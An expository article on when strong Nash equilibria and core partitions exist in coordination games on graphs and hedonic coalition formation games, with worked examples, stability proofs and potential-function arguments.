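# Existence and non-existence of strong Nash equilibria in coordination and coalition formation games

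## Strong equilibria, core partitions and how they are related

Game theory studies situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. Its standard notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In a strong Nash equilibrium, or strong equilibrium, there is also no group of players who can all gain by changing their choices together. Robert Aumann introduced the notion in a 1959 paper, since republished as Aumann (2025), *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*.

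Strong equilibrium is most useful where players have a reason to move together. In a coordination game, each player picks an option, such as a phone network or a technical standard, and benefits when the people they deal with pick the same one. In a coalition formation game, players sort themselves into groups, such as clubs or research teams, and each cares about who else is in their group. An outcome in these games can be unstable even when no player gains by moving alone. Ten friends on a bad messaging service may each lose by leaving alone, yet all benefit if they leave together. Strong equilibrium rules out such outcomes, but some games have no strong equilibrium. Whether one exists depends on factors such as whether having more companions can ever hurt a player, and who is free to join whom.

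### Deviations by one player and by many

A strategic game has players 1 to n, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. A joint strategy s = (s₁, …, sₙ) assigns one strategy to each player, and pᵢ(s) is player i's payoff. Strategies here are pure, so players do not randomise. A coalition is any non-empty set of players, whether they form a group or only deviate at the same time.

Suppose the members of a coalition K switch strategies in a joint strategy s while everyone else keeps theirs, and call the result s′. The deviation is profitable if pᵢ(s′) > pᵢ(s) for every i in K. Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination Games on Graphs*, call s a k-equilibrium if no coalition of at most k players has a profitable deviation from it. With k = 1 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with k = n it is a strong equilibrium. The condition gets harder to meet as k grows because more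 coalitions might deviate.

*Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) described strong equilibrium as "a much stronger form of the Nash equilibrium notion". Its definition has the same two conditions: all members of the deviating coalition must gain, and the other players keep playing as before.

### The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game without a strong equilibrium. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect. In the table below, Row's payoff comes first.

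| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more by defecting than by cooperating (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 1. It is not strong because the players can switch to cooperation together and each get 3. Mutual cooperation is not a strong equilibrium because either player alone can defect and get 4. If only one player cooperates, that player gets 0 and can get 1 by defecting.

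John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but there is no counterpart to that theorem for strong equilibrium. A strong equilibrium must satisfy two conditions that can conflict. No single player can gain by moving alone, and, because the set of all players is itself a coalition, no other outcome can be strictly better for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection satisfies the first condition, and it fails the second because both players prefer mutual cooperation. Randomising does not help, since defecting also gives a higher payoff against any mixture of the other player's choices.

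Strong equilibrium counts the joint move to cooperation as a deviation, even though the move is arguably not very credible because each player would then want to break the deal. The weaker coalition-proof equilibrium disregards joint moves that some of the deviators would later undo.

Aumann was interested in repeated play, where players can respond to deviations. Call an outcome acceptable if, for every coalition, the players outside it can prevent its members from all getting more than the outcome gives them. Aumann reports that the main theorem of the 1959 paper equates the payoffs of a game's acceptable outcomes with the strong equilibrium payoffs of the same game repeated forever, where a player's payoff is the long-run average. Mutual cooperation in the table is acceptable, because either player can hold the other to at most 1 by defecting, and the two cannot both average more than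 3 when no outcome yields a total above 6. In the repeated game, each player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, so a player who defects first makes a single gain of 1, which vanishes in the average. In a one-shot game, the other players cannot respond to a deviation, and everything that follows concerns one-shot games.

### Coordination games on graphs

In what Apt and colleagues call a coordination game on a graph, the nodes are players. Each player picks a colour from their own list, and their payoff is the number of neighbours who picked the same colour. In the more general version, each link has a weight, and a player's payoff is the total weight of the links to neighbours with the same colour. For example, the colours might be mobile phone providers, with links between people who call each other. A player's list can be short because not every provider serves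 every customer.

A small case of one of their constructions shows why the size of the deviating coalition matters. Three players are all linked to one another, and each can choose either a private colour or a common colour x. Each also has a follower, who is linked only to that player and can choose only that player's private colour. Suppose all three players choose their private colours, so that each earns 1 from the follower. A player who switches to x alone earns 0. If two switch together, each earns 1 from the other, which is no improvement. If all three switch, each earns 2. The original colouring is therefore a 2-equilibrium but not a 3-equilibrium.

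The example extends from three players to m. If each player has m − 2 followers, the private colours give a payoff of m − 2, and each member of a coalition that moves to x gets one less than the coalition's size. The players therefore gain only if all m move together. This shows that an outcome can be stable against deviations by 99 players but not by 100. This game still has a strong equilibrium, which the players reach once all m have chosen x.

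### Hedonic games and the core

The other main setting is the hedonic game, which has no colours. Players form groups directly, and the outcome is a partition, which puts each player in exactly one group. Each player ranks the groups they could belong to and does not care how the players outside their group are arranged. Woeginger's (2012) survey, *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, traces the study of these games back to Drèze and Greenberg (1980). Many hedonic games are additively separable, meaning that each player assigns a fixed number to every other player and values a group at the sum of the numbers for its other members. If every two players assign each other the same number, the numbers are symmetric, and one can draw the game as a graph with weighted links.

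A coalition S blocks a partition if every member of S strictly prefers S to their current group. A core partition is one that no coalition blocks, and the core is the set of all such partitions. A coalition weakly blocks a partition if forming it would make no member worse off and at least one better off. The strict core is the set of partitions that no coalition weakly blocks, so it is contained in the core.

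Core partitions need not exist either. Woeginger gives an example with three players whose tastes run in a circle:

- Player a likes the pair ab best, then ac, then being alone.
- Player b likes bc best, then ab, then being alone.
- Player c likes ac best, then bc, then being alone.

None of the five partitions of the three players is stable. All three rank the group of three last, so any one of them would leave it. If all are alone, a and b would pair up. If a and b are together, b and c block, since b prefers c and c is alone. If b and c are together, a and c block, and if a and c are together, a and b block.

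A partition is in the core if no group of players would all prefer to break away and form their own group. It is Nash stable if no single player prefers joining another of its groups, or being alone, to staying. Neither property implies the other. Imagine five players who care only about the size of their group, like pairs best and like being alone least. One group of five is Nash stable, since a single player could only leave to be alone, but it is not in the core, since any two members would rather leave to form a pair. Two pairs and a leftover player form a core partition, because the paired players already have their favourite size, but it is not Nash stable, because the leftover player would rather join a pair. No partition of the five has both properties, because the groups in any core partition have at most two members, which leaves somebody alone. *Individual and Group Stability in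 Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) contains a five-player example that works like this.

### Turning a hedonic game into a strategic game

Strong equilibria can only be defined in a hedonic game once players have strategies. In *Hedonic coalition formation games*, Karakaya (2011) has each player choose one of n + 1 labels, which are the same for everybody. Players who choose the same label form a group, and each player's payoff is their ranking of that group. The Nash equilibria of this strategic game correspond to the Nash stable partitions of the hedonic game. Karakaya calls the partitions that come from strong equilibria strongly Nash stable.

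The labels determine what deviators can do. A set of players may form a new group by choosing a label that nobody uses. They may also join an existing group by choosing its label, without asking its members, or trade places between groups. The only restriction is that players who shared a group and do not deviate stay together.

If the hedonic game is additively separable with symmetric weights, the labelling game is a coordination game on a graph in which all players have the same n + 1 colours. In the games of Apt and colleagues, by contrast, players have their own limited lists of colours, and weights are never negative. Limited lists can make an outcome stable because players lack the colours they would need to deviate. For example, if two linked players have only the colours a and b respectively, they can never match, so the single possible outcome is trivially a strong equilibrium.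 In the hedonic game on the same link, they would form a pair.

Apt and colleagues note that negative weights can impose such restrictions in a hedonic game. One way is to add a player for each colour. Each original player then has a large positive weight to the colour players on their list and a still larger negative weight to the other colour players, and the colour players have equally large negative weights to one another. No original player will then stay in a group without a colour from their list. So coordination games on graphs are special cases of symmetric hedonic games that allow both positive and negative weights.

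### Why every strong equilibrium gives a core partition

Every strong equilibrium gives a core partition. Suppose some coalition S blocks the partition produced by a joint choice of labels. There are n players and n + 1 labels, so at least one label is unused. If all members of S switch to it, they form a group consisting of exactly S, which each of them strictly prefers to their old group. The deviation is therefore profitable, so the original choice was not a strong equilibrium.

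The converse fails because the core test only lets deviators form a group by themselves, while the strong equilibrium test also lets them join others. Consider three players a, b and c with symmetric weights ab = 2, bc = 1 and ac = 0.

| Partition | Payoffs of a, b, c | Core partition? | Strong equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 0, 0, 0 | no: a and b block | no |
| {a,c}, {b} | 0, 0, 0 | no: a and b block | no |
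| {b,c}, {a} | 0, 1, 1 | no: a and b block | no |
| {a,b}, {c} | 2, 2, 0 | yes | no: c joins a and b |
| {a,b,c} | 2, 3, 1 | yes | yes |

The partition {a,b}, {c} in the fourth row is in the core but is not even Nash stable. Player a already gets 2, the most a can get anywhere, and so will not join a blocking coalition. Players b and c will not form one either, because b would fall from 2 to 1. But c, who gets nothing alone, gains 1 by joining a and b. When all three are together, each player has the highest payoff the weights allow, so nobody can gain by any move. The group of all players is stable in this way whenever all weights are positive.

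Player c's arrival hurts nobody here. The three players fail to block only because a would be exactly as well off as before. They do weakly block, so the partition is not in the strict core. But a partition in the strict core can still fail to be a strong equilibrium. If the weight between a and c were −½ instead of 0, a would drop from 2 to 1½ when c moved in. Then {a,b,c} would not block {a,b}, {c} even weakly, and the partition would be in the strict core. Yet c would still gain by moving in, going from 0 to ½, and could do so without the consent of a or b.

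Karakaya makes this precise by distinguishing rights of membership. Under free entry, newcomers may join a group whatever its members think, as a citizen of one EU country can move to another without either country's permission. Under approved entry, as in a club, they may join only if no existing member is made worse off. Strong equilibrium in the labelling game corresponds to free entry, and the core corresponds to approved entry. If no player is ever indifferent between two groups, the core partitions are exactly those that survive every joint move in which newcomers need approval. The strict core partitions are exactly those that survive such moves when some deviators may merely break even, and this holds with or without indifference.

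Even a partition that is in the strict core and also Nash stable can fail to be a strong equilibrium, because players may swap places. Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, give a game with four players, each of whom finds two pairs acceptable and prefers solitude to every other group:

- Player 1 prefers the pair {1,2} to {1,4}.
- Player 2 prefers {2,3} to {1,2}.
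- Player 3 prefers {3,4} to {2,3}.
- Player 4 prefers {1,4} to {3,4}.

In the partition {1,2}, {3,4}, players 1 and 3 have their favourite partners. Player 2 would rather be with 3, and player 4 with 1, but neither can persuade the desired partner to leave. Player 2 would not gain by joining 3 and 4 either, as a group of three is worse than being alone. So the partition is stable against both breakaway groups and single moves. But if 2 and 4 trade places, the result is {2,3}, {1,4}, and each has the partner they wanted. Players 1 and 3 now have only their second choice, and they gain by swapping in turn, which restores the original partition. No other partition is even Nash stable, so the game has no strong equilibrium, although it has two partitions in the strict core. Checking only for breakaway groups misses swaps like the one between 2 and 4, who don't want to be together but each need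 the other to move.

In some games, free entry does not change which partitions are stable. Bilò, Gourvès and Monnot (2019), in *On a Simple Hedonic Game with Graph-Restricted Communication*, study a game where a group can function only if some member has links to all the others, and where everybody wants to be in the largest functioning group they can. They state that core partitions and strong equilibria coincide in this game. To see why, suppose a set of players profitably deviates from a core partition, in which all groups must be functioning. Let i be a deviator whose old group was the largest among the deviators' old groups, and let C be i's new group, which is larger still. The other deviators in C came from groups no larger than i's, so they gain too. Members of C who never moved also gain. If nobody left their old group, it has grown. If somebody did, that person is a deviator, so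 the old group was no larger than i's and hence smaller than C. Since everyone in C gains, C blocks the original partition, which therefore cannot have been in the core. The argument works because all members of a group have the same payoff, so whatever attracts the newcomers also benefits the incumbents.

The gap also depends on the rule for naming groups. *Stable Coalition Structures* (Abe, 2019) reviews two games that Hart and Kurz proposed in 1983, in which each player names a group that includes themselves. Under the stricter rule, a group forms only if all its members name it, and otherwise the players who named it end up alone. Under the looser rule, players who name the same group end up together even if its other members name different ones. If 1 and 2 name {1,2,3} while 3 names {2,3}, the stricter rule leaves all three alone, and the looser rule puts 1 and 2 together.

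Neither rule lets an outsider join a group uninvited. In the example with weights 2, 1 and 0, c can name {a,b,c}, but a and b still name {a,b}, so c stays alone. Deviators can regroup only among themselves, and players in a hedonic game care only about their own group, so stability under either rule reduces to the core, as Abe observes. The term "strong equilibrium of a hedonic game" is therefore ambiguous unless the rule for forming groups is specified. Below, it refers to the labelling game, where players can join any group freely.

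### Strict and weak gains

A deviation is profitable only if every member of the coalition gains strictly. If players could also deviate to help others without gaining themselves, even some very simple games would have no stable outcome. Apt and colleagues give the example of a path of three players with colour lists {a}, {a,b} and {b}. The players at the ends have no choice, and the middle player earns 1 either way, by matching the left end with a or the right end with b. Both outcomes are strong equilibria because the only player able to move has nothing to gain.

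A super strong equilibrium must also withstand coalitions in which no member loses and at least one gains. When the middle player chooses a, the payoffs from left to right are 1, 1 and 0. The middle and right players then form such a coalition, because if the middle player switches to b, it still gets 1 and the right player's payoff rises from 0 to 1. The middle and left players then have the same reason for the middle player to switch back. Neither outcome withstands these coalitions, so the game has no super strong equilibrium.

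The right-hand player in this deviation benefits without moving. With strict gains, it doesn't matter whether such players count as members of the coalition, because the players who move still gain if the others are dropped. With weak gains, a player who doesn't move may be the only one who strictly gains, and then the deviation counts only if the coalition includes that player.

A strongly Nash stable partition can be inefficient, because strong Nash stability only rules out deviations in which every deviating player strictly gains. Aziz and Brandl define a stricter version for hedonic games that also rules out deviations in which some deviating players gain and the others are no worse off. They show that this version implies membership of the strict core and Pareto optimality, which means that no other partition makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Ordinary strong Nash stability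 implies neither. In their example, players 1 and 2 are happiest in a pair and do not mind with whom. Player 3 is equally happy with 2 or 4, and player 4 prefers 1 or 2 to 3. The partition {1,2}, {3,4} is strongly Nash stable, since only player 4 has anything to gain. Player 4 would be better off in {2,3}, {1,4} and the others just as happy, but reaching that partition requires a move by at least one player who would not gain from it.

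## Why one group of everybody is stable when all weights are positive

In an additively separable hedonic game with no negative weights, putting all the players in one group is a strong equilibrium. The earlier game with three players and weights 2, 1 and 0 is an example. The general proof is short, and every game without a strong equilibrium violates at least one of the proof's assumptions.

### The proof

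Let N be the set of all players and vᵢ(j) the value that player i assigns to player j. In a group S, player i's payoff is the sum of vᵢ(j) over the other members of S. In N, it is the sum over all the other players. The second sum contains every term of the first, plus the values of the players outside S. Since none of these is negative,

Σ vᵢ(j) over j in S, j ≠ i  ≤  Σ vᵢ(j) over j in N, j ≠ i.

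So no group gives player i more than N does. If everybody is in N and some coalition deviates, each of its members ends up in a group that gives them at most what they had before, so the deviation is not profitable.

The argument works however the deviators regroup. It also rules out deviations in which one member gains and the others neither gain nor lose, so the outcome is a super strong equilibrium and the partition is in the strict core. Aziz and Brandl call a partition perfect if every player is in one of their most preferred groups. *Boolean Hedonic Games* (2015) notes that a perfect partition satisfies all the other stability concepts considered there. A perfect partition also maximises social welfare, the sum of all payoffs (*Hedonic Expertise Games*, 2020), because every payoff is as high as it can be.

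A game can have a strong equilibrium without having a perfect partition. In an example of Aziz and Brandl's, player 1 likes the pair {1,2} best, player 3 likes {2,3} best, and player 2 likes the group of all three best. Symmetric weights of 2 between 1 and 2, 2 between 2 and 3, and −1 between 1 and 3 produce these preferences. No partition gives all three players their favourite group. The group of three is a strong equilibrium because players 1 and 3 can each gain only by forming a pair with player 2, who would be worse off in either pair.

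### What symmetry adds

The proof compares the payoffs of one player at a time, so it makes no difference whether the values are mutual. Suppose that three players assign these values to one another:

- Player a assigns 2 to b and 1 to c.
- Player b assigns 2 to c and 1 to a.
- Player c assigns 2 to a and 1 to b.

The three players' preferences over pairs form a cycle and match those in Woeginger's example, which has no core partition. The players in that example rank the group of three last, but here it gives each player 3, more than any pair does, and it is stable.

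Symmetry matters once some weights are negative. If a assigns 1 to b and b assigns −1 to a, then b leaves whenever they are together and a follows whenever they are apart. This two-player game has no Nash stable partition, and so no strong equilibrium. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved in 2002 that symmetric weights guarantee a Nash stable partition whatever their signs. Gairing and Savani explain why in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (2015). With symmetric weights, social welfare rises whenever a single player moves to their own advantage, so a partition with the highest possible welfare must be Nash stable.

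That guarantee does not extend to coalitions. *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010) gives a six-player game with symmetric weights, some of them negative, that has no core partition and therefore no strong equilibrium.

### Other stable outcomes can be worse

The group of everybody need not be the only strong equilibrium. Consider four players on a path a–b–c–d, with weights 3 between a and b, 1 between b and c, 3 between c and d, and 0 between all other pairs.

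| Partition | a | b | c | d | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c,d} | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| {a,b}, {c,d} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The two pairs are also a strong equilibrium. Players a and d each have only one link and already get its full weight, so a profitable deviation could include only b and c. If b moves, alone or with c, it leaves a behind and gives up 3 for at most 1. The same is true of c, who would leave d behind.

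Players b and c would both like the pairs to merge, but a merger requires a or d to move, and neither would gain from it. If players were willing to move when their own payoff stays the same, a and b could join c and d. Player a would still get 3, and b would go from 3 to 4. The two pairs are therefore not a super strong equilibrium. They are not in the strict core either, because the group of all four weakly blocks them.

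This second equilibrium depends on a and d being exactly indifferent to each other. If they valued each other at even 0.01, all four players would gain from merging, and the two pairs would not be in the core. In any game where every player assigns a positive value to every other player, each player strictly prefers N to any smaller group, so N blocks every other partition. The group of everybody is therefore the only core partition and the only partition that a strong equilibrium can produce.

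There may still be other Nash stable partitions, and they can be much worse. One example has 100 pairs, each made up of a pianist and a singer. Every player has a link of weight 1 to their partner and to each of the other players in the same role. If the players stay in their pairs, each gets 1. A player who moves to another pair has a link to only one of its members and again gets 1, so the partition is Nash stable. In the group of all 200, everybody would get 100. The pairs are not a strong equilibrium, because the 100 pianists could leave to form their own group and get 99 each.

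Olsen (2009), in *Nash Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Community Structures*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game with symmetric, non-negative weights has a Nash stable partition other than the group of everybody. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly. Olsen studied these partitions because they resemble communities in a network, where members' ties to their own community are at least as strong as their ties to any other.

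Strong equilibria cannot be nearly as bad as the musicians' pairs. Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, prove that in a coordination game on a graph with non-negative weights, every strong equilibrium has at least half of the highest possible welfare. The labelling game for symmetric, non-negative weights is a game of this kind. A version of their argument shows that in these hedonic games the bound holds even for core partitions:

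1. Take any core partition. The group of everybody does not block it, so at least one player already gets as much as they would in that group, which is the total weight of their links. Set this player aside.
2. The remaining players do not block the partition either. So one of them already gets at least the total weight of their links to the other remaining players. Set this player aside too, and continue until nobody is left.
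3. This procedure counts each link once, when the first of its two players is set aside. The payoffs in the partition therefore add up to at least the total weight of all links.
4. In the group of everybody, both players on a link receive its weight, so social welfare is twice the total weight of all links. The core partition has at least half of that.

The two pairs on the path do better than the bound requires, with 12 out of 14.

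### Four assumptions

The proof that the group of everybody is stable relies on four assumptions. Without them, different things go wrong:

- **No weight is negative.** Otherwise a player may prefer a smaller group to the group of everybody, and the six-player game of Aziz, Brandt and Seedig has no core partition at all.
- **Everyone may join every group.** Otherwise the players may be unable to form the group of everybody, and the groups they can form may pull them in different directions.
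- **Groups can be of any size.** If the three players with circular tastes could only form pairs, they would be in the same position as the players in Woeginger's example, and no partition would be in the core.
- **A player's payoff never falls when somebody joins their group.** If payoffs were averages instead of sums, a player with one companion worth 1 would lose when a companion worth 0 arrived, and some games with such payoffs have no core partition.

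The first and fourth assumptions are equivalent when payoffs are sums, but not always for other payoffs. With averages, a newcomer can do harm even if all the values are non-negative. The proof does not need sums, however. If each player's payoff were the value of the best companion in their group, a newcomer could never reduce it, and the group of everybody would again be perfect. This would change if players also preferred the smaller of two groups with equally good best companions, as they do in a class of games that Aziz and Brandl discuss. Two players who liked each other best would then prefer a group with nobody else in it.

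If no weights are positive, being alone gives every player 0, which is the most they can get, so the partition in which everybody is alone is perfect. An additively separable hedonic game without a strong equilibrium must therefore have both positive and negative weights. Gairing and Savani likewise observe that the problem is trivial for Nash stability unless weights of both signs are present.

This too depends on which moves players are allowed to make. Gairing and Savani compare hedonic games with party affiliation games, in which each player must join one of two parties. If all weights are negative, every player would prefer to be alone, but with three or more players, some must share a party. A Nash equilibrium still exists, but finding one is as hard as a well-known optimisation problem that researchers do not expect to have a fast algorithm.

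### Limited lists of colours

Coordination games on graphs meet all of these assumptions except the one that everyone may join every group, because players can only choose colours from their own lists.

The same proof works if some colour is on every player's list. When all players choose that colour, each gets the total weight of all their links, which is the most they could get, so the outcome is a strong equilibrium. If the graph consists of several parts with no links between them, it is enough for each part to have a colour that all its players can choose.

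When the players have no colour in common, positive weights do not guarantee even a 2-equilibrium, an outcome from which no player or pair of players can profitably deviate. Rahn and Schäfer construct a counterexample with positive, symmetric weights. Its graph contains a triangle, and the players' colour lists allow only one of the triangle's three links at a time to have the same colour at both ends. In a hedonic game with the same graph and weights, all the players could form one group.

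Adding a shared colour can also create a strong equilibrium in a game that has none. Apt and colleagues describe a game with eight players in which every link has the same weight and no strong equilibrium exists. They add the same new colour to every player's list. Everybody choosing the new colour is a strong equilibrium, and it gives each player strictly more than any outcome in which that player chooses something else. From any other outcome, the players who have not chosen the new colour can all switch to it together, and each gains.

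The earlier game with private colours has a strong equilibrium even though the followers cannot choose x, so a shared colour is not always necessary. When players have limited lists, existence therefore depends on which colours neighbours share and how their links are arranged, even if every weight is positive. In additively separable hedonic games with free entry and no size limit, a strong equilibrium can fail to exist only if some players like each other's company and others do not.

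## Potential functions: how existence is proved and how coalitions defeat the proof

Most games have no outcome that gives every player their highest possible payoff, but they may still have a stable outcome. The usual way to prove that one exists is to show that players who make profitable deviations one after another must eventually run out of them. A potential function is a quantity that rises with every such deviation. Coordination games with symmetric weights have a simple potential for deviations by single players, but a coalition's profitable deviation can lower it. This is why strong equilibria are much harder to guarantee than Nash equilibria.

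### Improvement paths

Apt and colleagues define a coalitional improvement path as a sequence of joint strategies that can start anywhere and continues as long as some coalition has a profitable deviation, with one such coalition deviating at each step. If the path ends, its last joint strategy is a strong equilibrium, because no coalition can profitably deviate from it. A game has the finite coalitional improvement property if every such path ends.

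The prisoner's dilemma lacks this property. From mutual defection, both players gain by switching to cooperation together. Row then gains by defecting, and Column gains by defecting too, which restores mutual defection. If players could only move alone, each move would add a defector, so the path would end after at most two moves. The joint move makes the cycle possible by cutting the number of defectors from two to zero.

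A coalitional potential assigns a value to each outcome so that every profitable deviation by any coalition leads to an outcome with a higher value. A path of profitable deviations can then never return to an outcome it has left, so in a finite game every such path ends. An outcome with the highest value is a strong equilibrium, since any profitable deviation from it would lead to a higher value.

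The converse also holds: a finite game in which every path ends must have a coalitional potential. Apt and colleagues construct one by counting:

1. If every path ends, no path visits an outcome twice, because it could then go round forever. A finite game has only finitely many sequences of deviations without repetition.
2. Let P(s) be the number of sequences of profitable deviations that end in s, including the sequence that consists of s alone.
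3. Suppose a coalition can profitably deviate from s to s′. Adding s′ to each sequence that ends in s produces a different sequence that ends in s′. The sequence consisting of s′ alone is one more.
4. So P(s′) is at least P(s) + 1, and P rises with every profitable deviation.

This potential is of little use for finding an equilibrium, because computing it requires knowing all the paths. But its existence shows that looking for a potential is a fully general way to prove that all paths end.

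A game can have a strong equilibrium without having a coalitional potential. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma has a third option, quitting. If both quit, each gets 5, and if only one quits, both get 0. Quitting together is a strong equilibrium because 5 is the highest payoff in the game. But the players can still cycle through cooperation and defection, so the game has no coalitional potential. The game that Apt and colleagues create by adding a shared colour to their eight-player example also has a strong equilibrium. It has no coalitional potential either, because players who ignore the new colour can go on deviating forever.

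### Comparing lists instead of numbers

A single number that improves with every deviation can be hard to find. *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2009) instead uses a list of numbers, in games where players want to minimize their costs. The paper compares two lists by sorting each from largest to smallest and finding the first place where they differ. The list with the smaller entry there is lower. For example, (4, 4, 4) is lower than (5, 3, 3), although its entries have a larger sum. A game has the lexicographical improvement property if each outcome can be assigned a list of non-negative numbers so that every profitable deviation by a coalition lowers the list.

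Harks and colleagues prove that, for a finite game, this property is equivalent to the finite coalitional improvement property, and hence to having a coalitional potential. A coalitional potential gives the property directly, because reversing its sign and adding a constant to keep it non-negative produces a list with one entry. To get a potential from longer lists, they raise every entry to a high power M and add up the results. Squaring is not enough for the two lists above, since the sums are 43 for (5, 3, 3) and 48 for (4, 4, 4). Fourth powers give 787 and 768, which is the right order. In general, suppose the sorted lists first differ where the old one has v and the new one has a smaller number u. From that place on, the old list contributes at least vᴹ, and the new list at most uᴹ times the number of entries. For large enough M, vᴹ is bigger than that bound. Since a finite game has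 only finitely many possible deviations, some M works for all of them.

Their main application is to bottleneck games. In one example, drivers each pick a route and care only about the worst road on it, and a road never gets better when more drivers use it. Here the list can consist of the drivers' costs. Let c be the highest cost that any deviator has before a profitable deviation. A road can get worse only if some deviator has moved onto it. That deviator's new cost is below c and at least the cost of the road, so every road that gets worse still costs less than c. Drivers who had costs of c or more are therefore no worse off, and drivers who had less than c stay below c. At least one deviator drops from c to a lower cost, so the sorted list falls.

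All bottleneck games therefore have a strong equilibrium. An outcome with the lowest list is also fair in the sense that any change that helps one driver must hurt another whose cost was already at least as high.

The argument does not work for coordination games. A player who changes colour can hurt a neighbour with a much higher payoff or one with a lower payoff, so the sorted list of payoffs may get worse whether one compares from the top or from the bottom. However, a different quantity always rises when a single player deviates profitably.

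### Why links inside a coalition count twice

In a coordination game on a graph with symmetric weights, which may be positive or negative, let Φ be the total weight of the links whose ends have the same colour. Both players on such a link receive its weight, so social welfare is 2Φ.

If player i alone switches from colour a to colour b, Φ loses the weights of i's links to players with colour a and gains the weights of i's links to players with colour b. Player i's payoff changes by the same amount, so every profitable move by a single player raises Φ. A colouring with the highest possible Φ is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and every sequence of these moves ends. The earlier argument for Nash stable partitions in hedonic games with symmetric weights works the same way, with Φ as the total weight of the links within groups.

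Rahn and Schäfer show that games with individual preferences also have a potential for deviations by single players. An individual preference is a bonus that a player gets for choosing a certain colour, whatever the others choose. The potential is Φ plus the bonuses that the players receive. Social welfare is no longer a potential, because it counts each link twice but each bonus only once. For example, if a player gives up a link of weight 2 for a bonus of 3, the player gains 1 and the potential rises by 1, but the neighbour on that link loses 2, so welfare falls by 1.

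Now suppose that a coalition K makes a profitable deviation. Let I be the change in the same-colour weight of the links inside K, and let B be the change for the links between K and the other players. Links between two outsiders keep their status. An inside link pays two members of K, and a link to an outsider pays only one, so

sum of the members' gains = 2I + B.

Φ counts every link once, so

change in Φ = I + B.

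Subtracting one from the other gives the central identity:

**change in Φ = sum of the members' gains − I.**

For a coalition of one, I is zero and Φ rises by the player's gain. In a larger coalition, the members may gain by matching with one another, which makes I positive. Φ stays the same if I equals their total gains and falls if I exceeds them.

One example is the earlier game with private colours, in which each of m linked players has m − 2 followers. The table shows what happens when all m players switch to the common colour x.

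| m | Payoff of each deviator | Sum of gains | I | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 → 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 → 1 |
| 3 | 1 → 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 → 3 |
| 4 | 2 → 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 → 6 |
| 10 | 8 → 9 | 10 | 45 | 80 → 45 |

When m = 4, the deviators gain a total of 4 and their eight followers lose a total of 8, so social welfare falls from 16 to 12.

In the game with m = 4, Φ is highest only when all players choose their private colours. This colouring is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but not a strong one. Every improvement path still ends, because the only profitable way to give up a private colour leads to the strong equilibrium in which all four players choose x. The game must therefore have a coalitional potential, although Φ is not one.

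In a finite game without a strong equilibrium, every improvement path eventually returns to an outcome it has already visited. The changes in Φ add up to zero over such a cycle, so by the identity, the values of I add up to the sum of all the deviators' gains, which is positive. The deviators therefore build up more weight with one another than they give up by separating together. They lose the difference in other moves, when one player on a link leaves and the other stays. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, the players start cooperating together and stop one at a time.

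Rahn and Schäfer prove that coalitional deviations can cycle even if each deviator's payoff nearly doubles at every step, but not if it always more than doubles. Their examples come from a broader class of games, in which each linked pair receives a common payoff that depends on both players' choices. When all weights are equal, Φ can fail to rise only if the links inside the deviating coalition contain a cycle.

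### Two colours are always enough for stability

If a game has only two colours, the problem with inside links disappears. Every deviator must switch to the other colour. Two deviators who had the same colour before still have the same colour afterwards, and two who had different colours still differ. No link inside the coalition changes its status, so I = 0 and the identity becomes

change in Φ = sum of the members' gains.

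Φ therefore rises with every profitable deviation by any coalition. This makes it a coalitional potential, so the game has a strong equilibrium. Since social welfare is 2Φ, every outcome that maximizes welfare is a strong equilibrium.

Apt and colleagues state this theorem for links of equal weight. They credit Konishi, Le Breton and Weber with proving in 1997 that a strong equilibrium exists when there are two colours and all players can choose both. The result of Apt and colleagues also covers players who can choose only one colour, and shows that all improvement paths end. When every link has weight 1, each deviator gains at least 1, so Φ rises by at least the size of the coalition. A path therefore has at most as many deviations as there are links.

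The argument from the identity requires only that the weights be symmetric, so they can be unequal, and some or all can be negative. It also holds when players have individual preferences, because a bonus goes to only one player, so the members' gains and the potential both count it once. The party affiliation games of Gairing and Savani, in which everybody must join one of two parties, therefore have a strong equilibrium as well as a Nash equilibrium.

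Without symmetry, a Nash equilibrium may not exist. In the earlier two-player game with values 1 and −1, one player wants to match the other's colour while the other wants to differ, so there is no Nash equilibrium with two colours.

A third colour can bring the problem back, because two players with different colours can then both move to a colour that neither of them had. The link they gain with each other adds to both their payoffs but only once to Φ. The players in the table do this when they leave their private colours for x.

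### Games with continuous strategies

Counting arguments do not work when players choose from a continuous range, such as how much to produce or contribute. The gains along an improvement path can get smaller and smaller, so the path may go on forever even if a potential exists. Harks and colleagues show that their method still works if the list also varies continuously with the players' choices and the strategy sets are compact, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded. An outcome with the lowest list then exists and is a strong equilibrium. If the list is not continuous, a lowest list may not exist.

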